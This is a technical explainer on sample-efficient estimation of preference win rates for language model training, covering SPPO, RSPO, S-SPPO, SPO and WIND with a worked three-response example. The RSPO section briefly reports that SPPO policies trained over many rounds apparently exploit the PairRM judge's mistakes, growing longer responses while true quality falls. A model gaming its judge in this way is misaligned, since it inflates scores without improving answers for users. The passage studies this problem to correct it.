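# Sample-efficient estimation of preference win rates for language model training

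## What a preference win rate is and why training uses it

Much of the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant uses comparisons, in which a judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes responses like the winner more likely. The preference win rate of a response is the probability that it wins such a comparison against another response from the same model. Several training methods use this number directly by raising the probability of responses that usually win and lowering the probability of responses that usually lose. Nobody can compute a win rate exactly for a real model, so these methods estimate it from samples, which require computing time and judging.

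### Judges, labels and win rates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy and written π, so π(y) is the probability of response y. The notation omits the prompt because everything below concerns one prompt at a time.

The judge may be a person, a small model trained only to compare responses, or a large language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. A comparison is one query to the judge about one pair. A hard label records only whether a response won, as 1 or 0, while a soft label gives its probability of winning, such as 0.7. A single person supplies hard labels, and the average over many people approaches a soft label. A language model can supply soft labels directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) assigned each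 response its own token and converted the judge's log-probabilities for the two tokens into a probability. Such judges are sensitive to which response comes first, so the researchers queried the judge about every pair twice in each order and averaged the four results.

The win rate of y is its probability of winning, averaged over opponents drawn from the policy:

p(y) = Σ π(y′) · P(y beats y′), summed over all responses y′.

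A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a model has only three possible responses to some prompt: A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.9, and C beats A with probability 0.6. A response that meets a copy of itself ties, which counts as 0.5. Then

p(A) = 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.54,

and the same sum gives 0.48 for B and 0.43 for C. B has the most lopsided victory of the three but meets A half the time, and A usually beats it.

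The average win rate under the policy is always 0.5, because every win for one response is a loss for another. In this example, 0.5 · 0.54 + 0.3 · 0.48 + 0.2 · 0.43 = 0.5. Each response's win rate depends on the policy, so it can change as the policy changes. If the model learned to answer A every time, p(A) would fall to 0.5 and p(C) would rise to 0.6. An estimate of p(y) therefore becomes outdated as training proceeds, and most methods draw new responses at each round.

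### Why not a single score

The better-known way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model that gives each response one number and then trains the policy to earn a high average reward. Rewards are usually linked to comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is a strong assumption because it makes the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.9, A must beat C with probability of about 0.95. In the example, A beats C with probability 0.4, so the preferences form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

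Cycles can arise even when no individual holds cyclic preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three raters and three responses, A, B and C. From best to worst, one rater ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the last A, B, C. Two of the three raters therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

How often this happens in practice depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues took outputs from groups of three models on AlpacaEval, a common instruction-following benchmark, and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the share was about 4% to 8%, and it was highest when the three models were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% regardless of how close they were. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the models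 when they averaged over all instructions. They attribute the weaker judge's cycles largely to its inability to tell the responses apart and its bias towards one position in the prompt. Those cycles are therefore poor evidence for the game-theoretic methods, because a training method that represents them is representing a fault in the judge.

There is a reason to prefer win rates even when preferences contain no cycles. Munos and colleagues construct three responses that fit Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and require the policy to choose the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that proportion gives an average reward of about 0.73, while always choosing the third gives log 2, about 0.69. The mixture has the higher average reward, but the third response beats it in head-to-head comparison with probability 50/99, slightly more than half.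 The criteria disagree because average reward includes the size of a lead on the score scale, whereas a win rate measures how often a response is preferred. Without the restriction, the second response is best by both criteria. Softer restrictions are routine, though, since nearly all these methods penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed earlier model, called the reference model.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go further and argue that win rate is the only way to score a model that the preference data themselves support. They impose two conditions. First, when the prompt, the model's response and the opponent's response are all fixed, the score must increase with the probability that the model's response wins. Second, if a model is a mixture of two others, its score must be the same mixture of their scores, and the same must hold for mixtures of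 prompts and of opponents. Any model is a mixture of fixed responses, so by the second condition its score is an average over individual pairs of responses. By the first, each pair contributes h(P(y beats y′)), where h can be any strictly increasing function. Average reward belongs to this family (with h as the log-odds) only if Bradley-Terry holds.

The argument depends on the mixture rule. Someone who values variety across repeated answers, or who minds rare terrible answers more than in proportion to their frequency, has reason to reject that rule. The theorem also does not specify the opponent or h. The win rate p(y) uses the current policy as the opponent and the simplest h, the probability itself.

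Zhang and Ranganath's own experiments suggest that the right objective is not enough to ensure a high win rate. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, varying h, the penalty weight (β) and how they estimated the judge's probabilities. Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice of h was reliably best. The training loss a run reached predicted its win rate better than any of these design choices did. Estimating each win rate from a single sampled opponent may have contributed to these results, but it cannot fully explain them, because ordinary RLHF, which needs no opponent, also fell well short of what theory predicted.

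A more practical motive is that the field reports results as win rates. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, as *ELSPR* (2025) notes, both have a strong language model compare the responses of two systems. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) is typical. Its main result is that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.71% to 45.32% over three rounds of training, after a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. However, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports a case in which training raised the expected win rate largely by turning losses into draws, while outright wins did not increase. Benchmarks also use a fixed outside model as the opponent, whereas p(y) uses the policy itself. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the choice of fixed opponent, so a model that does well against one may not do well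 against another.

### The preference game

If the value of a response depends on the responses it is compared with, "the best policy" needs a definition. Munos and colleagues define it by treating training as a game, an approach they call Nash learning from human feedback. Two players each choose a policy, the judge compares a response from each, and each player's payoff is its probability of winning. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can increase its payoff by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against every other policy.

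In the example, any single response is a bad choice for a player because another response beats it. The equilibrium instead chooses A with probability 4/7 (about 0.571), B with probability 1/7 (0.143) and C with probability 2/7 (0.286). Each response wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so no other policy can win more often than that. Munos and colleagues consider such mixtures an advantage when groups of people want different things. A reward model can lead a policy to put all its probability on a response that is only slightly ahead, and a tiny change in the population can move all of it to a different response, while the equilibrium changes smoothly.

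Their practical version adds the penalty for leaving the reference model. It subtracts from each player's score β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between that player's policy and the reference model. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. They tested several choices of opponent on a summarisation task, with a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the final judge. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94.3% of the time but beat an RLHF baseline only 14.8% of the time. A policy trained against itself beat the baseline 48.9% of the time, and one trained against a mixture of mostly itself and a little of the starting model beat it 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues do not claim to have shown that their approach is better than RLHF, since the two rely on different learned models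 and they did little tuning. The gap between the fixed opponent and the moving ones is stronger evidence, because those runs shared the same settings.

Not everyone accepts the equilibrium as the right target. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that it guards against a worst-case adversary, which may make it more pessimistic than fine-tuning requires. The objection is fair, because a deployed assistant has users but no adversary choosing rival answers. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) supports the game formulation but cites an impossibility result that no smooth, learnable way of setting the payoffs from pairwise preferences can guarantee in general that the unique equilibrium is the desired policy. Other work enlarges the game instead, as in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), where each policy faces a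 population of opponents.

### The exponential update

The standard way to approach the equilibrium is to adjust the policy in rounds. In each round, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(η p(y)). The step size η sets how strongly the win rate counts. Written out, with π′ for the new policy,

π′(y) = π(y) · exp(η p(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π(y) · exp(η p(y)).

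The normalising constant Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt but differs between prompts. Taking logarithms gives the form that the training methods actually use:

log(π′(y)/π(y)) = η p(y) − log Z.

The left side of the equation is the log-ratio, which anyone with access to both models can compute for any given response. The right side is the value the log-ratio should have, so training can use it as a target and adjust the model until the two match. With η = 1 in the example, Z is about 1.650 and log Z is about 0.501.

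| Response | Old probability | Win rate | Log-ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.039 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.021 | 0.294 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.43 | −0.071 | 0.186 |

The update lowers C's probability, although C's equilibrium probability is higher than its starting one. C does badly against the current policy because B is too common, and its win rate will recover once B becomes rarer. In a game like this one, where the equilibrium uses every response, the exact update never brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy increases by log Z − η/2 each round, which is about 0.0009 here and is zero only when all win rates are equal. The policy circles the equilibrium, but the average of the policies over many rounds converges. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language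 Model Alignment*, prove that the average policy's distance from equilibrium, measured by how much a rival could gain against it, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds if η shrinks at the same rate.

An average of many large models is awkward to store and run, so researchers have looked for versions in which the latest policy converges. Munos and colleagues obtain one by pulling the policy partway back to the reference model before each update and drawing opponents from the result. The KL divergence from the penalised game's equilibrium to their policy is then at most 8/(β²(T+1)). However, the penalty moves the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this bias with a modified update whose latest policy converges to the original equilibrium, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive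 probability.

All these results assume that p(y) is known, which is realistic in the example with three responses but not for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and p(y) is an average over all of them. Z is even harder to compute, because it sums over every response and needs the win rate of each. These quantities can only be estimated by sampling, and a single sample is very noisy. One hard label for A against a random opponent is 1 with probability 0.54 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.5, while the best and worst win rates in the example differ by only 0.11. Soft labels vary less, but they are still 0.5, 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which opponent is sampled.

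Two sampling schemes deal with this noise. SPPO, a method from Wu and colleagues, draws K responses to each prompt, has the judge compare them with one another, and averages the results to estimate each win rate before training on it. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proposes drawing two responses to each prompt, making one comparison, and training directly on the noisy label, so that a regression over the whole dataset averages out the noise. Both schemes require someone to collect prompts, the model to generate responses, and the judge to make comparisons. For each prompt, the scheme in *Faster WIND* needs two responses and one comparison, while SPPO needs K responses and a number of comparisons that grows as K².

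## Estimating the win rate from many responses per prompt

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) estimates win rates before training begins, and makes the estimates more accurate by using extra responses and comparisons for the same prompt.

### One round of SPPO

Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds each. In each round they used a different third of the roughly 60,000 prompts in the UltraFeedback collection. Each round has five steps.

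1. The current policy generates K = 5 responses to each prompt. Sampling uses temperature 1 and no truncation, so the responses come from the policy's own distribution, as the definition of p(y) requires.
2. The judge compares every pair. The judge is PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that reads two responses and outputs a score for how much better the first one is. A logistic function turns the score into a soft label. Nothing forces the scores to agree with a single ranking, so cycles can occur.
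3. Each response's results are averaged over all K responses, including the response itself, which counts as a tie. With p̂ for the estimate, p̂(yᵢ) = (1/K) Σ P(yᵢ beats yₖ), summed over k = 1 to K.
4. Only the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores go into the training data. The algorithm also works with all five, but Wu and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with earlier methods that train on pairs.
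5. Training minimises the squared error (log(π′(y)/π(y)) − η(p̂(y) − 1/2))² over the two remaining responses. The resulting model is the current policy in the next round.

The last step is the exponential update with two substitutions. The estimate p̂(y) stands in for p(y), and η/2 stands in for log Z.

The three-response example shows how the estimates behave. The true win rates there are 0.54 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.43 for C. Suppose the five draws are A, A, B, B and C. Then

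p̂(A) = (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.4)/5 = 0.56,

and the same average gives 0.50 for B and 0.38 for C. SPPO trains on A with a target of 0.06η and on C with a target of −0.12η. If the draws had been A, A, A, B and C, the estimates would have been 0.52, 0.46 and 0.48, which puts C ahead of B. SPPO would still choose C as the loser, because it ranks by average score and not by average probability. Scores are log-odds, and on that scale C's heavy loss to B counts for more than it does in a win rate. (Choosing the extremes also biases the estimates, since a response can come first partly through lucky opponents.)

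With K = 5 responses per prompt, there are K(K−1)/2 = 10 distinct pairs. A round of 20,000 prompts needs 100,000 responses and 200,000 comparisons, and three-fifths of the responses serve only as opponents. Raising K to 10 would double the responses but raise the comparisons from 10 to 45 per prompt. If the judge is sensitive to the order of the two responses, each pair needs at least two queries, one for each order. This many comparisons is manageable with PairRM, which is much smaller than the policy, but would be very expensive with human judges.

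### What a larger K buys

The noise in p̂ comes from the choice of opponents. For a fixed response y, let σ² be the variance of its result against one random opponent. Its K − 1 opponents are drawn independently from the policy, so its average result against them has mean p(y) and variance σ²/(K−1). Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many opponents.

For A in the example, soft labels give σ of about 0.11, so four opponents bring the standard deviation down to 0.056, which is still half the distance between the best and worst win rates. Hard labels give σ of about 0.5, so the standard deviation with four opponents is 0.25. Matching the soft-label accuracy with hard labels would take about 80 opponents, or 3,240 comparisons per prompt if every response were compared with every other. The scheme therefore depends heavily on a judge that can output probabilities.

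The self-comparison adds a second effect. It contributes exactly 1/2 to the average with weight 1/K, so

E[p̂(y)] − 1/2 = ((K−1)/K) · (p(y) − 1/2).

The estimate is biased towards 1/2, with its distance from 1/2 multiplied by 0.8 at K = 5 and by 0.5 at K = 2. Signal and noise shrink by the same factor, so no information is lost, but the regression target also shrinks. On average, SPPO with K = 5 has the same targets as it would with an unbiased estimator and a step size of 0.8η.

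| K | Comparisons per prompt | Variance of the average against opponents | Shrinkage factor | Effective step size when η = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | σ² | 0.50 | 500 |
| 3 | 3 | σ²/2 | 0.67 | 667 |
| 5 | 10 | σ²/4 | 0.80 | 800 |
| 9 | 36 | σ²/8 | 0.89 | 889 |
| 17 | 136 | σ²/16 | 0.94 | 941 |

An experiment that varies K while holding η fixed therefore also changes the scale of the target. This happens in Wu and colleagues' own test of K = 2 against K = 5, because their K = 2 formula averages the single comparison with a self-comparison, which counts as a tie. Their separate loss for the case where only one pair is available leaves out the self-comparison, so the same comparison result produces a target twice as large. Leaving out the self-comparison and dividing by K − 1 fixes the problem, as does multiplying η by K/(K−1).

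### Replacing the normalising constant

In the exact target, η p(y) − log Z, the term log Z depends on every possible response. One could estimate Z by drawing B further responses, comparing each with the K existing ones and averaging exp(η p̂), but this would take KB more comparisons. Wu and colleagues instead replace log Z with the constant η/2. A response then has a target of zero if it wins half the time, and should become more probable if it wins more often and less probable if it wins less often.

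They support the constant by working out log Z in two extreme cases as K grows. In the first, a fair coin decides in advance which response in each pair always wins. Every response then wins about half its comparisons, so Z approaches exp(η/2) and log Z approaches η/2. In the second, the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins. Win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

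log Z → log((exp(η) − 1)/η).

This is about 0.54 when η = 1, close to η/2. When η = 1000, the value used in the experiments, it is about 993, nearly η. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 because part of their motivation was that human preferences can be intransitive and irrational. They suggest that the constant could also be tuned.

The coin-flip case gives the smallest possible value of log Z. The average win rate under the policy is always 1/2 and the exponential function is convex, so log Z is at least η/2, with equality only when every win rate is 1/2. Whenever some responses are better than others, SPPO's targets are too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt.

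The error is negligible when the step size η is small. In the three-response example with η = 1, log Z is 0.501 and SPPO uses 0.5. With η = 1000, log Z is about 539 and SPPO uses 500. The exact update would then double A's probability to almost 1, a log-ratio of 0.69. SPPO's target for A, given its true win rate, is 40, which no policy can reach because it would need a probability far above 1. The error is larger with the strict ordering. A response that beats 90% of the others has an exact target of about −93, since the few responses above it should take nearly all the probability, but SPPO gives it a target of +400.

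If SPPO fitted its targets closely, these errors would be serious. Wu and colleagues defend the constant differently, as a baseline. Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, raise the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline, the same number for every reward, leaves the expected update unchanged because the probabilities must sum to one and cannot all rise together. It only affects how noisy the update is. As a baseline, the constant should be close to a typical reward but need not equal log Z.

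Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, give a similar reason for keeping 1/2 in their extension of SPPO. In theory, they note, the average win rate would be the best baseline for reducing variance, but they worry that a small batch would estimate it badly, so they use its value at convergence, 1/2. That worry doesn't apply here, because the average win rate is 1/2 in every round, and so is the average of the K estimates for any prompt. However, the argument that a baseline does no harm assumes that the training responses are ordinary samples from the policy, and SPPO's selected winners and losers are not.

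### What a step size of 1000 does

At K = 5, a response that is certain to beat all four opponents has p̂ = 0.9 rather than 1, because the average includes its tie with itself, which counts as half a win. With η = 1000, its target is 400, the largest possible, while a response that loses every comparison has a target of −400. A log-ratio of 400 means multiplying the response's probability by about 10^174.

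Training stops long before that. Wu and colleagues use a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and move on to the next round after one pass over 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, which is about 310 updates if each batch holds 64 prompts. To see what such short training does, write ℓ for the current log-ratio. The gradient of the squared error for one response is

2(ℓ − η(p̂(y) − 1/2)) · ∇ log π′(y).

For a winner with p̂ = 0.9, the multiplier starts at −800. If training raises ℓ to 10, making the response 22,000 times as probable as before, the multiplier is still −780. As long as log-ratios stay far below their targets, the loss pushes each response's probability up or down with a nearly constant force proportional to p̂(y) − 1/2. This is a policy gradient with the win rate as reward and 1/2 as baseline. The squared error can still move a log-ratio to its target and stop there only when the response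 is near a tie. For example, an estimate of 0.51 has a target of 10, which a response might reach.

Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient because it generates all of a round's responses before the first update. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the squared error matches a policy gradient, up to a constant factor, if the responses come from the model being trained. Within a round, this condition holds only at the first update, and only before selection. The match worsens as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data.

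The learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves in a round, so the resulting policy does not approximate the exact exponential update with η = 1000, which in the example would have collapsed onto a single response. Instead, η mostly multiplies the gradient, and even this has little effect with the many language model optimisers that rescale gradients automatically. Similarly, moving from K = 2 to K = 5 changes the shrinkage factor and raises the average target by 60%, but when the targets are out of reach, this is mainly another common multiplier. The change would matter much more if η were small enough for training to fit its targets.

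### Errors that more opponents cannot remove

As K grows, p̂(y) approaches the win rate according to PairRM, including any systematic errors PairRM makes. Two extensions of SPPO use the same sampling method and try to limit the effect of these errors.

SPPO measures each log-ratio against the previous round's policy, so nothing keeps the model close to its starting point over many rounds. Tang and colleagues' method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO), addresses this drift. They ran SPPO on the Mistral model for nine rounds. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 26.4% after the first round to 29.2% after the third, then fell to 22.9% by the eighth. The uncorrected win rate peaked later, at 31.0% in the sixth round. The average response grew from 1,802 characters to 3,402 by the ninth. Tang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, meaning that the policy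 has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The growth in length fits this explanation, since Wu and colleagues suggest that PairRM favours long responses.

Like SPPO, RSPO draws five responses per prompt, compares all pairs with PairRM and fits the same targets. Its loss also penalises distance from the reference model. RSPO estimates this penalty from the same samples, so it needs no extra comparisons. On Mistral, the best version penalised the KL divergence in both directions and reached a length-corrected win rate of 35.4% after three rounds, compared with 29.2% for the best of the nine SPPO rounds. On the Llama model, a penalty in one direction raised the win rate from SPPO's 38.8% to 43.7%.

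It is less clear why the penalty helps so much. The best penalty weights were 0.1 and 0.5, while Tang and colleagues say that adding a penalty requires no change to a method's existing settings, which for SPPO include η = 1000. If η was 1000 in these runs, the loss raises the log-probability of a response with p̂ = 0.9 with a gradient of size 800. If that log-probability is already 20 above its value under the reference model, the larger penalty opposes this with a gradient of only 20. The gradients from the winning and losing responses partly cancel in the model's parameters, so the penalty may have more influence than these numbers suggest, but the published results do not show whether this explains the benefit. RSPO's convergence theorem does not explain it either, because the theorem requires a step size no larger than the penalty weight.

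Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, look at a different error. They found that PairRM often gives a near-certain win to one of two responses that say almost the same thing, so SPPO trains hard on distinctions that may not exist. Their method keeps SPPO's K samples and its winner and loser, but shrinks the target when responses are similar:

new estimate = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (p̂(y) − 1/2).

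Here S is a similarity between 0 and 1, which a separate text-embedding model computes. In general, S is the response's average similarity to all the others, but in practice S-SPPO uses only the similarity between the winner and the loser to save computation. If that similarity is 0.95, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.52, and with η = 1000 the target falls from 400 to 20. The self-comparison in SPPO also shrinks estimates towards 1/2, but by the same factor everywhere. The factor in S-SPPO differs between prompts, so it changes which prompts influence training most.

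The correction relies on similar texts being about equally good. This is reasonable for two paraphrases of the same advice, but two nearly identical solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in one digit that makes one of them wrong. In that case, S-SPPO would weaken a useful label. The method has a second component, which pushes the model's internal representations of the winner and loser apart. Chen and colleagues report a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 47.5% for the Llama model, well above the 38.8% that Wu and colleagues reported for SPPO. Since the full method includes both components, this figure alone does not show how much the corrected win rates contribute.

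### Using the share of wins as a reward

If SPPO in practice behaves like a policy gradient, one could skip the regression and use the win rate directly as the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) independently developed this idea in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method has almost the same name, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Its reward for a piece of behaviour is the share of comparisons that behaviour wins against other samples from the policy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward. For a language model answering a single prompt, the idealised version of SPO is the same exponential update that SPPO approximates.

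Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot, where it can reuse earlier attempts as opponents. The algorithm stores the most recent 10 to 100 attempts in a queue, compares each new attempt with all of them, and then replaces the oldest with the new one. Each new attempt thus has dozens of opponents without extra sampling, although some come from slightly older versions of the policy. This works because every attempt is at the same task. A language model's response to one prompt can't serve as an opponent for a response to another, so Swamy and colleagues note that each prompt needs at least two responses of its own. They count this as a disadvantage compared with a reward model, which can score a response alone.

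The SPO experiments compare the method with training on a reward model that is updated as the policy changes. On a problem with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO came very close to the equilibrium, while the reward-model approach usually settled on a single option. On control tasks where a true reward determined the preferences, SPO learned about as fast or faster. The comparison between the two methods assumes that the judge can be queried often and does not try to limit the number of queries, so it provides little evidence about which method uses them more efficiently.

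The result most relevant to language models comes from an experiment with noisy labels, in which Swamy and colleagues flipped the judge's answers at random with a fixed probability. SPO still matched the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others. The researchers had expected this, because SPO learns no model of the preferences that could average out the noise. It averages only over the opponents of each attempt, whereas a reward model is a regression fitted to comparisons from many attempts.

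## Fitting a regression to one comparison per prompt

Yang and colleagues designed WIND as a substitute for repeatedly training a model to imitate the best of N of its own responses, which takes more compute. WIND uses a regression to average out noisy labels, as a reward model does, but it trains on win rates directly. Its sampling scheme would also work with SPPO's update.

### The regularised update

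SPPO looks for the equilibrium of the game without a penalty, while WIND looks for the equilibrium of the penalised game. With π_ref for the reference model, WIND's exact update is

π′(y) = π(y)^(1/(1+βη)) · π_ref(y)^(βη/(1+βη)) · exp(η p(y)/(1+βη)) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging shows how this differs from the plain exponential update:

log(π′(y)/π(y)) = η [p(y) − β log(π′(y)/π_ref(y))] − (1+βη) log Z.

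The term in square brackets is the win rate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a response is about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model, the penalty is β. When β = 0, there is no penalty, and the update is the plain exponential one.

The penalty changes where training ends up. In the three-response example, with the starting policy as the reference model and β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium gives A a probability of 0.63, and B and C just under 0.19 each. Without the penalty, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. The penalised equilibrium is slightly exploitable, since always answering A beats it 51.9% of the time.

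In exchange, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues adapted their update from magnetic mirror descent, an existing algorithm for penalised games. If η is no larger than β, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + βη in every round. This linear convergence is eventually faster than the 1/T rate that Munos and colleagues proved for their method. WIND also draws opponents from the current policy, rather than from the mixture of the policy and the reference model that Munos and colleagues use.

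Linear convergence can still be slow. With β = η = 0.1, the divergence is guaranteed to shrink only by a factor of 1.01 per round, so halving it could take 70 rounds. Yang and colleagues trained their language models for three rounds. The condition on η is sometimes stricter than necessary. They show that the exact update converges even if η exceeds β, provided that a reward determines the preferences and training starts from the reference model. Their small-scale tests used η = 1 with β between 0.01 and 0.1.

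Yang and colleagues define preferences through a reward, so the response with the higher reward always wins and cycles cannot occur. However, their convergence proof assumes only that each preference probability lies between 0 and 1 and that the two responses' chances of winning sum to 1. The result therefore also holds for games with cycles, such as the three-response example.

### One round with two responses

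The exact update needs p(y), which WIND replaces with the result of one comparison. A round has four steps.

1. Draw M prompts and, for each, two independent responses y and y′ from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge to compare them, and write v for the label that y receives.
3. Compute the regression target for y's new log-probability, which is [log π(y) + βη log π_ref(y) + ηv]/(1+βη) − log Z.
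4. Choose the model that minimises the squared difference between log π′(y) and this target, averaged over the M prompts. This model is the policy for the next round.

As written, the algorithm includes only y in the loss and uses y′ only as the opponent. The same comparison also gives y′ a label, 1 − v, and SPPO's loss for a single pair trains on both responses.

With SPPO's 20,000 prompts per round, this takes 40,000 responses and 20,000 comparisons, against SPPO's 100,000 and 200,000.

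### Why the noise averages out

A hard label is either 0 or 1, so it is almost always wrong as a win rate. No response in the example has a win rate near either value. Training on these labels still works because of a standard fact about squared error, which Yang and colleagues state as a lemma.

Let u be the input to a regression and v the label. For a given u, the label can take different values, and m(u) is their mean. Then any prediction rule g satisfies

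E[(v − g(u))²] = E[(v − m(u))²] + E[(m(u) − g(u))²].

To prove this, we write v − g(u) as the sum of v − m(u) and m(u) − g(u) and square it. This gives the two squares on the right and a cross term, 2(v − m(u))(m(u) − g(u)). For a fixed u, m(u) − g(u) is constant, and v − m(u) has mean zero because m(u) is the mean of v. The cross term therefore averages to zero for every u, and so overall. Only the last term on the right depends on g, so the expected loss is smallest when g(u) = m(u).

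In WIND, u is the prompt together with the response y, and v is the result of comparing y with a random opponent. The mean of v is, by definition, the win rate p(y). The expected loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the true win rate, plus the variance of v. No model can remove this variance, because the input does not include the opponent.

For example, in 1,000 comparisons, response A would be compared with another copy of itself about 500 times, with B about 300 times and with C about 200 times. If a coin flip settles ties, A would win about 250, 210 and 80 of these, or 540 in total. The labels would then be about 540 ones and 460 zeros, and the single number that fits them best is their average, 0.54.

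| Prediction for A | Squared distance from 0.54 | Variance of the label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.2484 | 0.2500 |
| 0.54 | 0 | 0.2484 | 0.2484 |
| 0.60 | 0.0036 | 0.2484 | 0.2520 |
| 1.00 | 0.2116 | 0.2484 | 0.4600 |

The loss has its minimum at the correct value, 0.54, but the minimum is very shallow. A model that ignores A's advantage and predicts 0.50 has a loss less than 1% above the best possible. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the win rates. Soft labels reduce the variance to 0.0124 without moving the minimum.

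The lemma describes a model that fully minimises the expected loss, but the same averaging happens in ordinary gradient training. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the label, so replacing p(y) with a noisy label whose mean is p(y) makes each update noisier but leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

WIND also allows other losses, which first convert the model's log-probability into the win rate it implies. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, has the same minimiser as squared error, provided the implied win rate stays between 0 and 1. The noise-contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell real labels from random ones, has a different minimiser in the form Yang and colleagues published. If the random labels are fair coin flips, the best-fitting value for a response with a true win rate of 0.9 is about 1.17, which is too high to be a probability.

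### Whether more opponents are "unnecessary"

Yang and colleagues conclude from the lemma that "estimating the conditional mean with multiple samples is unnecessary", and that two responses per prompt are enough. This is correct about the ideal minimiser. If each label is the average result against several independent opponents, its mean is still p(y) and only its variance falls. The term that depends on the model is the same, so the best model is too. (This leaves aside SPPO's self-comparison, which does move the minimiser.)

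With a finite dataset, however, the fitted model differs from the ideal one by an amount that depends on the variance. If the only task were to estimate A's win rate from hard labels, reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.01 would take about 2,500 draws of A with one opponent each, or about 620 draws with four opponents each. More opponents per response therefore reduce the error for a given number of prompts. The lemma doesn't show whether this reduction justifies the extra comparisons, because it contains no sample size.

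The calculation for A also assumes that the same response appears many times. A language model rarely produces the same long response twice, so each response in the dataset usually has a single label. Training then has to average across different responses that the model treats alike. If 1,000 prompts ask for recipes and the responses with numbered steps win 54% of their comparisons, training will raise the probability of numbered steps about 540 times and lower it about 460 times, for a small net increase.

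This averaging works for qualities that many responses share, but less well for those particular to one response, such as a wrong oven temperature in an otherwise good recipe. A model flexible enough to memorise every label would reproduce the zeros and ones instead of averaging them. A single pass over the data with a low learning rate makes memorisation less likely, but neither the lemma nor the algorithm requires training to stop after one pass.

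Yang and colleagues assume that the model is expressive enough to represent the exact update. Their convergence result needs this assumption, because without it even unlimited data would not reproduce the exact update. The case for using a single opponent does not depend on it. The expected loss would still split into the same two terms, and its minimiser would be the available model closest to the exact update. That model is the same whatever the number of opponents.

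The label's mean equals p(y) only if the opponent y′ is drawn from the current policy, independently of y. Opponents from an earlier policy would give the win rate against that policy instead. Filtering can also shift the mean, even when it looks harmless. For example, discarding pairs of identical responses would raise A's average label from 0.54 to 0.58 and lower B's from 0.48 to 0.47 and C's from 0.43 to 0.41. The distance from 1/2 would double for the most common response but grow by only a quarter for the rarest. This shift tends to matter more for one-word answers, which often repeat exactly, than for long responses, which seldom do.

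The regression still requires a value for log Z. Yang and colleagues derive their method for a model that gives every possible response an unnormalised score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities, so any value of log Z would work for such a model. But a language model computes a response's probability one token at a time, and the probabilities of all responses already sum to one, so it can match the targets exactly only if they use the true log Z.

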